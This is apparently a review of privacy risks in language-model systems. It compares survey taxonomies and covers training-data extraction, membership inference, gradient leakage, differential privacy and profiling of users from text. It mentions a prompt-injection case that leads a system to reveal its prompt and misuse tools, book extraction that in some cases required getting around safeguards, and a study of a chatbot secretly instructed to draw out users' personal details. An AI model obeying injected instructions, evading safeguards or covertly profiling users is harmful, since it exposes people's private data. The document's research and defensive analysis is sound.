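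The order of the three stages in De Maio and colleagues' scheme is also a problem. They write that models begin to interact with users "once deployed", and that this is the inference phase, yet they list deployment after inference, as the final stage. This order makes no sense as a timeline, since inference would come before the deployment it depends on.

The scheme works better if inference and deployment are treated as two parts of the same period, where inference is what passes between the user and the model, and deployment is everything around the model. This reading agrees with their remark that deployment weaknesses come from the model's interaction with its surroundings, and that changing the model alone seldom fixes them.

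Matching events is therefore safer than matching stage names when merging lists. An entry that Wang and colleagues place under deployment may belong with De Maio and colleagues' inference entries, because both concern a user sending a prompt. Stage definitions can also affect estimates of how much research exists. De Maio and colleagues find deployment the least studied of their three stages, but the result could be quite different if deployment included answering prompts.

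### Periods of time or boundaries of trust

Most people picture stages as a sequence, but they can also be divided at trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between people, organisations or parts of a system that shouldn't automatically trust each other. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that their stages are "not merely chronological" but also security boundaries.

Within a few seconds, the clinic's receptionist types a question to the assistant, the retriever fetches a letter from an outside specialist, and the model calls a tool that sends an e-mail. These three steps belong to one stage if stages are divided by time. But the receptionist wrote the question, the specialist wrote the letter, and the tool acts with permissions that the clinic granted. A check on what the receptionist types will not catch an instruction hidden in the specialist's letter. Hashemi Natanzi and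 Tang put each step in a separate stage with its own defences.

Wang and colleagues also draw boundaries, by listing who might be malicious in each scenario. In pre-training, these are the people who contribute data, the upstream developer who trains the model, and the downstream developer who downloads it. The downstream developer can inspect the parameters and try to extract training text long after training has ended. Wang and colleagues still count this as a pre-training risk, so their "pre-training" covers everyone who handles the corpus or receives the finished model files, rather than a period of time.

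The 2024 version used "user" for both a person who downloads a model and a customer typing into a chatbot. The change to "downstream developer" for the first is an improvement, because the two have very different access to the model.

A list of malicious parties can miss risks if it leaves a party out. Wang and colleagues say that deployment involves a single threat model, the malicious user, yet in the same chapter they describe an eavesdropper who intercepts a model's output and reconstructs the prompt from it. The provider does not appear as a possible adversary in that scenario. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang do include an insider or operator with access to logs, prompts and data stores, who is the first person to worry about for the daughter's question.

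*Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, sorts threats by source and impact instead of stage, arguing that earlier classifications coped poorly with threats that cross stages or modules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang keep the stages but allow attack categories to overlap. In their example, an instruction hidden in a retrieved document makes the system reveal its prompt and then misuse a tool. Recording every stage of such an attack preserves more information than choosing one, but makes the entry longer.

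### Chats that become training data

Suppose the chatbot's provider later uses the daughter's conversation to train its next model, which is plausible given the terms of service that Mireshghallah and Li examined. The stages then form a loop, because a conversation with one model becomes training data for the next. In a sequence that starts with training, the conversation would come too late to count as training data.

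One solution is to define the stages separately for each version of the model. A user's conversation that is later used for training then belongs to inference for the current version and to data collection for the next. Stages of different versions can also overlap in time, because the provider keeps serving the old model while it trains the new one. For such a service, "before deployment" is ambiguous unless the writer names the version.

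Trust boundaries make the loop easier to describe. The conversation crosses a boundary when the provider copies it, manually or automatically, from the chat log to a training set. Its likely readers, previously the provider's staff, a court or a thief, may then include anyone who uses the next model. The provider has to apply the daughter's opt-out and filter out names at the copying step. After that, erasing the log no longer erases every copy of the sentence.

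The feedback loops that the surveys discuss mainly involve machine-written text. De Maio and colleagues discuss model collapse at length, in which a model gradually loses variety and accuracy as developers repeatedly retrain it on the output of models. In their example, a crawler collects model-written articles and forum posts, which end up in the next training set. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that errors and traces of attacks can reinforce themselves if nobody records where such text came from.

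Such loops can also carry personal information. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer about Ana on a website, a crawler may collect details of her prescription again after she has deleted the original post. The daughter's conversation takes a different route, which is easy to miss in these surveys. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's list of sources for large-scale pre-training includes web crawls, forums, synthetic data and examples written by people, but not customers' chats. Wang and colleagues list "conversational texts", but their example is Reddit.

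### Where data collection belongs

A scheme that starts with the training run leaves out earlier harm, such as the exposure of Ana's post to the staff who handle the corpus. De Maio and colleagues avoid this by including data collection in training, but their general description of that stage is about dangers to the model, such as malicious or low-quality data. Wang and colleagues include collection in pre-training and observe that a corpus too large for anyone to check will inevitably contain names and health records. The harm they describe occurs later, when the model reproduces these details.

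A separate stage lets Hashemi Natanzi and Tang name problems that exist before there is a model, including unknown consent and poor records of where text came from. The defences also differ from those for a finished model, and include detecting personal details, removing near-duplicates and controlling who has access to the data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish "passive contamination", such as the accidental inclusion of Ana's post, from the deliberate poisoning of a corpus. They also warn that heavy filtering can remove minority dialects and specialised technical text.

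Still, one collection stage at the start is not enough, because data is collected more than once. In 2024 Wang and colleagues named a malicious data contributor in three of their five scenarios: pre-training, fine-tuning and RAG. In Ana's case, a developer gathers the web pages, and the clinic chooses the letters for fine-tuning and fills the document store. It is more reliable to ask, for every stage that takes in data, who collected it and whether they were entitled to.

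### Writing down the stages of one system

Readers can avoid most of these ambiguities by writing down four things for each stage:

1. the first event
2. the last event
3. who controls the stage
4. what data it holds

Somebody should be able to date each event. "The clinic loads a letter into the store" works, but "the system goes live" doesn't, because people may disagree about when that happened. The table below gives datable events for the clinic, assuming it fine-tunes a model and has an outside provider run it.

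| Stage | First event | Last event | Who controls it | Data it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the corpus | A crawler copies the forum page | The developer fixes the text for a training run | Developer | Ana's post, among much else |
| Pre-training | The run begins | The developer releases the model | Developer | Corpus, gradients, parameters |
| Fine-tuning | The clinic selects old letters | The clinic accepts the adjusted model | Clinic, with any contractor it hires | Patient letters, new parameters |
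| Document storage | The clinic loads a letter | The clinic deletes the letter and its embedding | Clinic | Letters, embeddings |
| Answering | The receptionist sends a question | The answer reaches the screen | Clinic and provider | Question, retrieved letters, answer |
| Record-keeping | The provider logs the exchange | The provider deletes the last copy | Provider | Questions, answers, perhaps retrieved letters |

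The last column matters because the choice of safeguard depends on where the data is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want every privacy evaluation to state that location. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives with every question, and a secret there needs different protection from a letter in the store.

The rows overlap in time, as they should, because a letter may stay in the store for years while an answer takes seconds. Every copy of the data needs a row. To check this, the clinic can follow one letter through the system and make sure that the last column lists each place where it is kept. If the clinic backs up its store, the backups need their own row, because a letter deleted from the store may remain in the backup.

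The clinic should also check what happens to the data after the last event in each row. If the provider trains on its customers' conversations, the record-keeping row needs an arrow to a new row for collecting training data, labelled with the next version of the model. If nobody at the provider can say when it deletes logs, that is a risk even before the clinic considers any attacks.

A risk from any survey can then go into the row for the events it involves, regardless of the stage the survey lists it under. Wang and colleagues describe the theft of retrieved documents under deployment, but it involves both the storage row and the answering row. The clinic can deal with it by restricting what the retriever may fetch or by checking the answer.

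### When three stages are enough

Three stages are enough for a simple system in which one organisation controls everything. For example, a company might train a model on its own manuals, offer it on its own website, and keep no conversations. Separating pre-training from fine-tuning would add little here, and there is no document store or agent to consider.

Three stages also suit an introductory briefing, because De Maio and colleagues' stages correspond roughly to three kinds of remedy. Weaknesses from training become embedded in the parameters, where they are difficult to detect, so developers do best to prevent them. At inference, attackers can keep adjusting their prompts in response to the model's replies, so defences need regular revision. Fixing weaknesses from deployment often requires changing the application's design.

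Dividing a stage further is useful when control or data changes hands within it. In the clinic's system, for example, "training" would cover both the web pages that a developer scraped and the letters that the clinic selected. In 2024 Wang and colleagues left privacy out of their chapter on fine-tuning because they considered the risks the same as in pre-training and deployment. The techniques are largely the same, since an attacker can extract a memorised letter in much the same way as a memorised web page. But responsibility differs, because only the clinic could have kept Ana's letter out of the fine-tuning set. The chapter doesn't cover that problem and gives advice on poisoned data instead.

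A workable rule is to split a stage if its two halves would have different entries for control or data, and to merge neighbouring stages if their entries would be the same. A clinic that rents a finished chatbot can merge Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's first four stages into one row for the supplier's work, since it controls none of them and holds none of the data. A clinic that downloads a model should keep packaging separate, because the files may contain malicious code that runs when someone loads them. Either clinic may want to split "deployment and maintenance", since the logs contain patients' words and a software update normally doesn't.

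## Classifying leaks of training data

A survey almost certainly lists extraction and membership inference, whatever stages it uses, and most surveys add gradient leakage. All three expose text that a developer used for training, but they differ in what the attacker learns and what the attacker needs beforehand.

| Leak | What the attacker learns | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The text itself | The model's outputs, and often the words that come before the text |
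| Membership inference | Whether a text was in the training data | The text, the probabilities that the model gives it, and preferably a similar model trained without it |
| Gradient leakage | Text from a recent step of training | The updates that participants send during training, and the model's parameters |

Most surveys give each leak a single entry, which hides the effect of repetition during training. The same attack can fail on a text the model was trained on once and succeed almost every time on a text it was trained on 64 times.

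### Getting the text out

In the classic extraction study, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated text from GPT-2 in three ways, ranked it in six ways by how much it resembled training data, and checked 100 candidates from each of the 18 combinations. Among these 1,800 candidates they found 604 different passages that GPT-2 had memorised, 32 of which contained contact details, such as a phone number. Because the candidates were chosen for their resemblance to training data, the success rate of about a third measures how accurately the attack identified memorised text and can't be used to estimate how much GPT-2 had memorised overall.

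Three years later, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked a commercial product, ChatGPT. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, they spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different training passages, including personal information about dozens of people. The attack produced up to 150 times as much training text as typical queries, according to the survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*.

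Researchers now mostly test models whose training data they know. They take a passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from that data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it writes the other 50. This test favors the attacker, who already has half the passage. But the usual version is also too strict, because it allows only one try and has the model pick the most likely token at every step. Chatbots normally pick with some randomness, so a user who asks again may get a different continuation.

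Probabilistic extraction takes the repeated tries into account. If a model produces a text with probability q on each independent try, the probability that the text appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose the model completes Ana's sentence correctly with probability 0.01 per try. The probability that the sentence appears at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 tries, and about 95% in 300. A tester who tried once would most likely have declared the sentence safe. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore counts a text as extractable if its probability of appearing within a set number of tries meets a set threshold.

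A tester with access to the model's probabilities can find q without running all those tries, by feeding the model the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each successive token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* for a passage of *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's first 13-billion-parameter Llama model. The result is 0.1431, so the model reproduces the passage about once in seven tries. The standard one-try test misses this because the model's most likely continuation differs slightly from the book.

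Small differences of that kind matter for privacy too, because a copy of a patient's record with a wrong comma can still expose the patient. In the same work, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 1.42% of the tested Wikipedia sequences exactly, at a rate of at least once per thousand tries. Including near-exact copies raised the share to 2.57%.

### When a match is only a good guess

A model can also reproduce a training passage without having memorised it, because the words are predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 similar passages from articles written after its training ended. The model cannot have memorised the later passages, so its success rate on them shows how often it can reproduce a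 passage by prediction alone.

When the model had to complete ten tokens, it was right on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the comparison passages, which were thought to be outside the training data. About a quarter of the apparent extractions could therefore be guesses. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. A long match is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a short one needs to be compared with the rate for guessing. Most of the facts people want to keep private, such as a phone number or the name of a drug, are only a few tokens long.

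The same comparison shows that a model can memorise much more than anyone could extract from it. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of the book higher probabilities than it gave any comparable passage in a later novel by the same author. But passages covering only 12.3% of the book were likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries. Some of the rest would need about 3 × 10^21 tries, which at a thousand a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The model showed practically no sign of having memorised *Killer Instinct*, another book in its training data.

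Estimates of memorisation vary widely, partly because methods and material differ. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. A list of risks that includes such a figure should also state the length of the passages, the number of tries and the kind of text.

### Books are easier than people

The most striking recent extractions are of novels. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get whole books out of four commercial models. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

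| Model | Share of the book recovered almost word for word | Did they have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they do not rank the models. They are also not typical, since Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright and most experiments recovered 10% or less. The four models are now old, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its app by the end of November 2025. Still, the results show that safeguards on a commercial product do not reliably stop it from revealing memorised text.

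A famous novel is a poor stand-in for Ana's post because people quote and copy the novel all over the web, while her sentence may exist in one place. Studies of personal details have less dramatic results that are harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested older multilingual models in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens that came before an e-mail address in the training data, the largest model completed about 1% of the addresses. The rate for phone numbers was about 0.2%.

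Even these successes were mostly guesses from clues in the prompt. If the text mentions Ana Ruiz and her employer's website, the model can guess her address without having memorized it. By Luo and colleagues' measure of overlap, the prompt already contained about 90% of the address when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. Many of the phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. Among prompts with few clues, the success rate was almost zero.

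In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took e-mail addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles from English web pages and translated the text that preceded them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. Given the translated text, several open models still produced the details, although the researchers checked a sample of the translations and found no sign that they had ever been online. A model tested only in English may therefore leak more than the test suggests.

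A translation usually keeps a person's name, so clues could also explain part of this. But recovery dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased the prompt in English. A paraphrase normally keeps the name too, so guessing from names does not easily explain the drop. The two studies used different models and data, and they don't settle how much personal information today's largest models have memorised.

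The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that plant personal information in the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without invented biographies, which they inserted a chosen number of times at random places in the pre-training data. When a biography occurred 16 times, an attacker who knew most of it could pick out the missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse. The model also retained some kinds of detail, such as e-mail addresses and occupations, differently from others, so extracting one fact from a document is little indication of whether the rest can be extracted.

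### Membership inference and the problem of dates

A membership inference attack flags a text as a member of the training data if the text's score passes a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works:

- *true positive rate*: the share of members that the attack correctly flags
- *false positive rate*: the share of non-members that it wrongly flags

A more lenient threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, so researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) that plots one against the other. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member of the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a claim about one person's record, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, such as 1%, is more informative.

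Early attacks on pre-training data seemed to work well, with AUCs of around 0.8. But the researchers usually didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated Wikipedia articles from before the model's cut-off date as members and later articles as non-members. Later articles mention later events and differ in subject and wording, so a program can tell the two groups apart without learning anything about the model's training. Das and colleagues found that simple classifiers that didn't use the model beat the reported attacks on several published tests, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*.

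Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the date difference between members and non-members. They attacked the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and used an existing split of that data, taking members from the training set and non-members from the test set. None of the five attacks reached an AUC above 0.6, except on code from GitHub.

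Duan and colleagues give two reasons. Developers train on an enormous corpus and go through it only about once, so each text leaves little trace. Members and non-members also overlap. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the "unseen" Wikipedia articles occurred in the training data. When the researchers changed a few words of a member, the attacks confidently classified it as a non-member. If somebody reposted Ana's sentence with a typo corrected and a crawler collected only that copy, a test of her original wording could wrongly clear the developer.

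### Stronger attacks on single texts

Near-chance results could mean that the model retains little trace of a text, or that the attacks were too weak to detect it. Simple attacks mostly measure how predictable a text is. A model may give a stock phrase a high probability without having seen it, and may give an unusual phrase a low probability even after training on it. A stronger attack compares the target model with reference models, similar models that did not train on the text.

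In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to study the likelihood ratio attack. For each text, about half the reference models train on it and half don't. The attacker infers whether the target model trained on the text by checking which group's losses the target's loss fits better. The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the larger ones were not consistently more vulnerable. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between a text's vulnerability to this attack and its vulnerability to extraction, so surveys have little basis for treating one as a measure of the other.

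Banaei and colleagues came closer to a real developer's training run. They repeated a late stage of pre-training for OLMo 2 1B, keeping the official data in the official order but swapping in 7,814 documents of their own. Each document had a partner of similar length, source and difficulty, and they chose which of the two to include by coin toss. The developer's published model, trained without any of the swapped-in documents, was an almost perfect reference.

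For documents that the model had seen once, the AUC was 0.767. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified only 3.8% of the documents in the training data, or 8.8% with a better statistic. If 200 of 100,000 documents were in the training data, an attack with the 3.8% detection rate would flag about eight of them and almost 1,000 of the others, so more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

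With a separate threshold for each kind of text, the attack caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Short, formulaic posts are apparently much easier to detect. These results relied on a perfect reference model, which no real attacker has. With a model that someone had retrained from the published recipe, the average over all kinds of text fell from 16.5% to 8.2%.

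Repeating a text in the training data quickly changes how well attacks work. The table combines two experiments that inserted text a known number of times. The biographies were added to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, which Wei and colleagues attacked using only its loss. The papers were added to the training data of OLMo 2 1B, which Banaei and colleagues attacked using their near-perfect reference.

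| Copies in the training data | AUC for biographies (Wei and colleagues) | Papers caught at a 1% false positive rate (Banaei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 6% |
| 2 | | 14% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 41% |
| 8 | | 79% |
| 16 | 0.90 | |
| 64 | 1.00 | |

The percentages are rough because they are based on only about 100 pairs of papers for each number of copies. But the trend is clear in both columns, and it explains why removing duplicates is an effective precaution. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which models generated ten times as many memorised tokens when their developers had not removed duplicates.

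### Testing a whole collection

The forum's operator has a much better chance than Ana of showing that a developer used the site, because evidence that is too weak for one document adds up over many. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in training, at the usual 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs with a retrained reference model, and 87 with an earlier published version of the same model, which anyone could download.

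A test with 13 documents also requires the operator to have comparable posts that were certainly not in the training data, which are hard to find if a crawler took the whole site. After the extra training, scientific papers that the model had not been trained on also became more predictable, because it had been trained on similar ones. This effect was larger than that of training on a paper itself. Without matched papers from the same field, a tester could mistake the effect of training on a subject for proof of training on a particular collection, and make a false accusation.

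A checklist should therefore have separate entries for inference about a person's record and inference about a collection. It also needs to name the data set being attacked, because some surveys use "membership inference" for attacks on a retrieval database as well.

### Why fine-tuning leaks more

The clinic's fine-tuning set is small, and developers typically train on such a set several times, both of which make memorisation more likely. Hayes and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone by training one small model once on a full data set and another of the same kind twice on half of it. Both models processed the same total amount of data, but the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 with repetition.

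Timing also matters, because models partly forget text from early in training. Wei and colleagues found that a model did not retain inserted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of pre-training, while texts confined to the last quarter were easier to extract than texts spread over the whole run. In Banaei and colleagues' run, documents from the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 updates had lost about four fifths of their measured peak effect by the end. Fine-tuning comes after pre-training, so much less later training is left to overwrite Ana's letter. Further training does not reliably remove the trace either. When Banaei and colleagues applied the developer's full process for turning their model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

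The risk also depends on how the clinic fine-tunes its model. Xiong and colleagues report that adjusting only the model's final layer carried the highest risk in one comparison, while methods that train a small set of added parameters reduced memorisation. They also describe an attack in which someone fine-tunes a model to make it reveal personal data from pre-training. A clinic that lets outsiders fine-tune its model therefore puts that data at risk as well as its own letters.

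*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning increased the amount of extractable personal data in models with fewer than four billion parameters, but not consistently in models with 8 to 12 billion. The larger models leaked more even before fine-tuning, so the difference was smaller. A careful test of the clinic's model would compare it with the original model, using letters from the fine-tuning set and similar letters that were left out.

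Wang and colleagues (2024) leave privacy out of their chapter on fine-tuning, which hides this difference between fine-tuning and pre-training. The clinic can learn little from attack success rates for web-scale pre-training about the risk to a few thousand letters that a model has been trained on five times. That is reason enough for surveys to give fine-tuning a separate entry.

### Is leakage from pre-training overrated?

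Mireshghallah and Li argue that word-for-word leakage of pre-training data poses no significant privacy, security or copyright risk, especially for text that occurred fewer than four times. Developers train on vast and varied corpora and go through them about once, which limits the influence of each text. Attacks have had limited success under these conditions. Mireshghallah and Li complain that 48.4% of the privacy papers they reviewed deal with leaks of training data, but that figure includes papers on leaks from fine-tuning, a risk they consider real and want people to take seriously.

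Later evidence mostly supports them on single personal texts. Even with a near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues could identify few of the documents a model had seen only once. Luo and colleagues found very little memorised contact information after removing the clues. Wei and colleagues also found evidence of dilution. They inserted the same texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the model trained on the larger corpus retained them less well.

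A few months later, Ahmed and colleagues undermined the claim about copyright by recovering nearly all of a protected novel from a commercial product. The limit of "fewer than four times" is also doubtful, because Banaei and colleagues detected 41% of papers at exactly four copies, with a 1% false positive rate. Larger models memorise after fewer repetitions, and most of the controlled experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones. The GPT-2 results include a random identifier that occurred in only one training document, although one document can repeat a string many times.

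Researchers even disagree about what one of the key studies, by Huang and colleagues, found. Mireshghallah and Li cite it for the view that a model memorises less late in training, because it has learned to encode text more generally. Xiong and colleagues cite it for the view that late versions of a model memorise rare text more readily. Wei and colleagues' experiment with timing fits the second reading better, but it measured what the finished model retained, which favours text seen recently.

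On present evidence, "overrated" is a fair description of the danger to one person's unrepeated post. It is wrong for repeated text, which includes many of the leaked passwords in Common Crawl that Mireshghallah and Li themselves cite, and it doesn't apply to an organisation that wants to know whether a developer used its whole archive. A provider could reasonably spend less effort on Ana's forum post than on the logs of her daughter's chats, but it still has to remove duplicates and look for credentials before training.

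### Gradient leakage in shared training

Gradient leakage requires no memorisation, because the attacker observes the training. When the five hospitals train their shared model, each sends the server a gradient computed from its own letters.

The simplest leak comes from the table in which the model stores a list of numbers for each token. In many designs, a training step changes only the rows for tokens that occurred in the text. If the row for the name of a rare drug has a non-zero gradient, the drug was in one of the letters. To get the word order back, an attacker can guess a text x′, compute the gradient that it would have produced, and keep adjusting the guess to reduce the difference

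‖∇L(x′) − g‖

where g is the gradient that the hospital sent and ∇L(x′) the gradient for the guess. When the two match closely, x′ may be the original letter.

The attacker needs the current parameters and one hospital's own update, both of which the server normally has. The attack is easiest when an update comes from one short text. Averaging over many letters or several training steps mixes their traces, which makes them harder to separate. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of all the updates, makes the attack harder for the same reason.

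Gradient leakage is therefore a serious risk for the hospitals, but not for a clinic that fine-tunes a model alone on its own computer. A survey that lists it under "training" without mentioning shared training could lead the clinic to look for a risk it doesn't have.

### What differential privacy bounds

All the figures so far describe particular attacks, and a better attack could do more damage tomorrow. Differential privacy instead limits every possible attack on a record, including ones that nobody has invented. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one record, such as Ana's letter. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

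Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing the letter can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Developers usually provide this protection by capping how much each record can contribute to the gradient and adding random noise before they update the model.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to declare Ana's letter a member. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

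true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can identify at most 2.7% of the training set's members. With ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000, so the formula sets no limit on how many members the attacker can identify at that false positive rate. Readers therefore need the value of ε to judge how much protection a model trained with differential privacy offers.

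Extraction has a similar limit. The probability that the model writes out Ana's sentence is at most e^ε times what it would have been without her letter, plus δ. This is strong protection if the sentence is hard to guess. The model may still produce a sentence that is easy to guess, but it could have done so without her letter.

The guarantee covers one record, so duplicates weaken it. If ten letters repeat the same fact, the ε for removing all ten is ten times as large. The clinic can avoid this by treating everything about a patient as one record, but that requires more noise for the same protection. Nazare and colleagues describe private training as costly and harmful to the model's usefulness. Removing a record after training is not an easy substitute, because none of the three unlearning methods that Wei and colleagues tested could erase the chosen texts without also damaging the model's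 knowledge of similar ones.

Protection against gradient leakage depends on who adds the noise. If the server adds it after collecting the updates, the finished model has the privacy guarantee, but the server has already seen each hospital's raw gradient. To protect its letters from the server, a hospital must add noise before sending its update, or the hospitals must combine noise with secure aggregation.

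The inequality doesn't limit what a model learns from other people's data. If hundreds of letters show that patients on drug X have a certain illness, somebody who knows that Ana takes the drug can work out her diagnosis, whether or not her own letters are in the data. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect data used in earlier training. The clinic can limit what its model retains from Ana's letters, but its ε doesn't cover her forum post if the original developer trained on it without such a guarantee.

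## Classifying leaks through prompts and deductions about people

Some privacy threats arise while a model is running. Even perfectly private training would not stop them, because they don't depend on the model having memorised anything about anyone. Ana's daughter, for example, typed the name of the drug into the chatbot herself, and a stranger could paste Ana's forum posts into a model and ask where she lives.

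Leaks through prompts and deductions differ in whose information is at stake and who learns it. A user discloses information by typing it into a prompt. The model, or the company that runs it, can deduce more than the user typed, for instance that she is caring for a parent. A third person can also use a model to find out about somebody else, who may never have used a chatbot. Surveys mix these cases up. Shanmugarasa and colleagues, for example, support their warning about users' prompts with an experiment on Reddit posts, whose writers had not prompted a model.

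### What people type into chatbots

The best measurement of disclosure comes from real chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users to request their own data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donate it. The donated data contained 138,000 conversations with 825,000 turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer) from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers used GPT-4o to mark every user message that contained personal data. These messages appeared in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. Locations were the most common type of personal data, followed by details about family and friends, then health.

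These rates are rough. In a check of 262 turns, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79% accurate. The GDPR also defines personal data broadly, so a conversation can count because it mentions a town. Participants needed at least 100 past conversations, which excluded casual users, and nearly two thirds were under 35. People with embarrassing chat histories may have declined to donate them. But participants wrote most of their prompts before they were asked to take part.

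That is an advantage over WildChat, a much larger public collection of conversations with a free chatbot. Although WildChat's users agree twice to publication, some still typed in sensitive information, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). WildChat's creators automatically removed names and e-mail addresses, but other researchers later found sensitive data that the filters had missed.

The high rank of family and friends matters for classification because a list that treats prompt disclosure as a risk people take with their own data leaves out people like Ana, whose daughter typed the question about her.

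### What the system can deduce

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes memory, where a system brings back pieces of earlier prompts, from inference, where it draws conclusions about users that they did not state. If a user mentions that the pharmacy by her mother's tram stop was closed, the system has a record of the pharmacy and can infer the mother's neighbourhood. If the provider saves that inference separately, deleting the original message won't remove it.

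In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the US to judge what a model could infer about a person from snippets of text. The participants did only a little better than chance. The usual advice not to share anything sensitive is therefore hard to follow, because users don't know which sentences reveal something about them.

An operator can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) simulated a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its user's home location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, and the researchers told the simulated users not to reveal these facts. Across 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed correctly 59% of the time. Its 68% accuracy for sex is only modestly better than the roughly 50% expected by chance, but its 60% for location would be very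 hard to reach by luck. For ethical reasons, the study involved no real users, so it remains unclear how well this would work on people.

### Profiling strangers from their posts

Surveys usually cite the main experiment by Staab and colleagues. The researchers took 520 random Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments posted from 2012 to early 2016 in forums where people were likely to mention personal matters. They read the comments and labelled eight attributes wherever they could: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They kept the 1,066 labels they were reasonably certain of. Then they gave the comments to nine models, without the names of the forums, and asked for three guesses per attribute.

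GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and worst on income (63%). One typical clue was a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised the comments and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. When they used a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86% to about 55%.

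The 85.5% is a share of the facts that a human reader had already found, so it doesn't mean that a model can profile 85% of Reddit users. About a quarter of the labels were in the easiest group, where people had mostly stated the fact outright, so finding them takes reading rather than deduction. Du and colleagues add that the accuracy would probably drop on unselected posts, and that the attacker had to decide in advance which attributes to look for.

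Later systems have weakened both objections. AutoProfiler, from 2025, uses four cooperating agents to collect a person's raw posts and decide what is worth extracting. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoProfiler's accuracy as 85–92%. Makhlouf and colleagues tested ten open models, including recent ones, on 525 invented examples that Staab and colleagues had published. Within the Llama 2 and Qwen3 families, larger models generally guessed better. Gemma 4 12B beat the larger Qwen3 14B, but the researchers also used Gemma 4 12B to grade the free-text answers, including its own. All ten models ran on the researchers' own graphics cards, so an attacker could also run them without any provider seeing the requests.

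### Locating photographs

Many photographs carry GPS coordinates in their metadata, and people who worry about privacy remove them. *GeoCloak* (2026) points out that the buildings, signs and plants in the picture remain, and models can use these to infer where it was taken.

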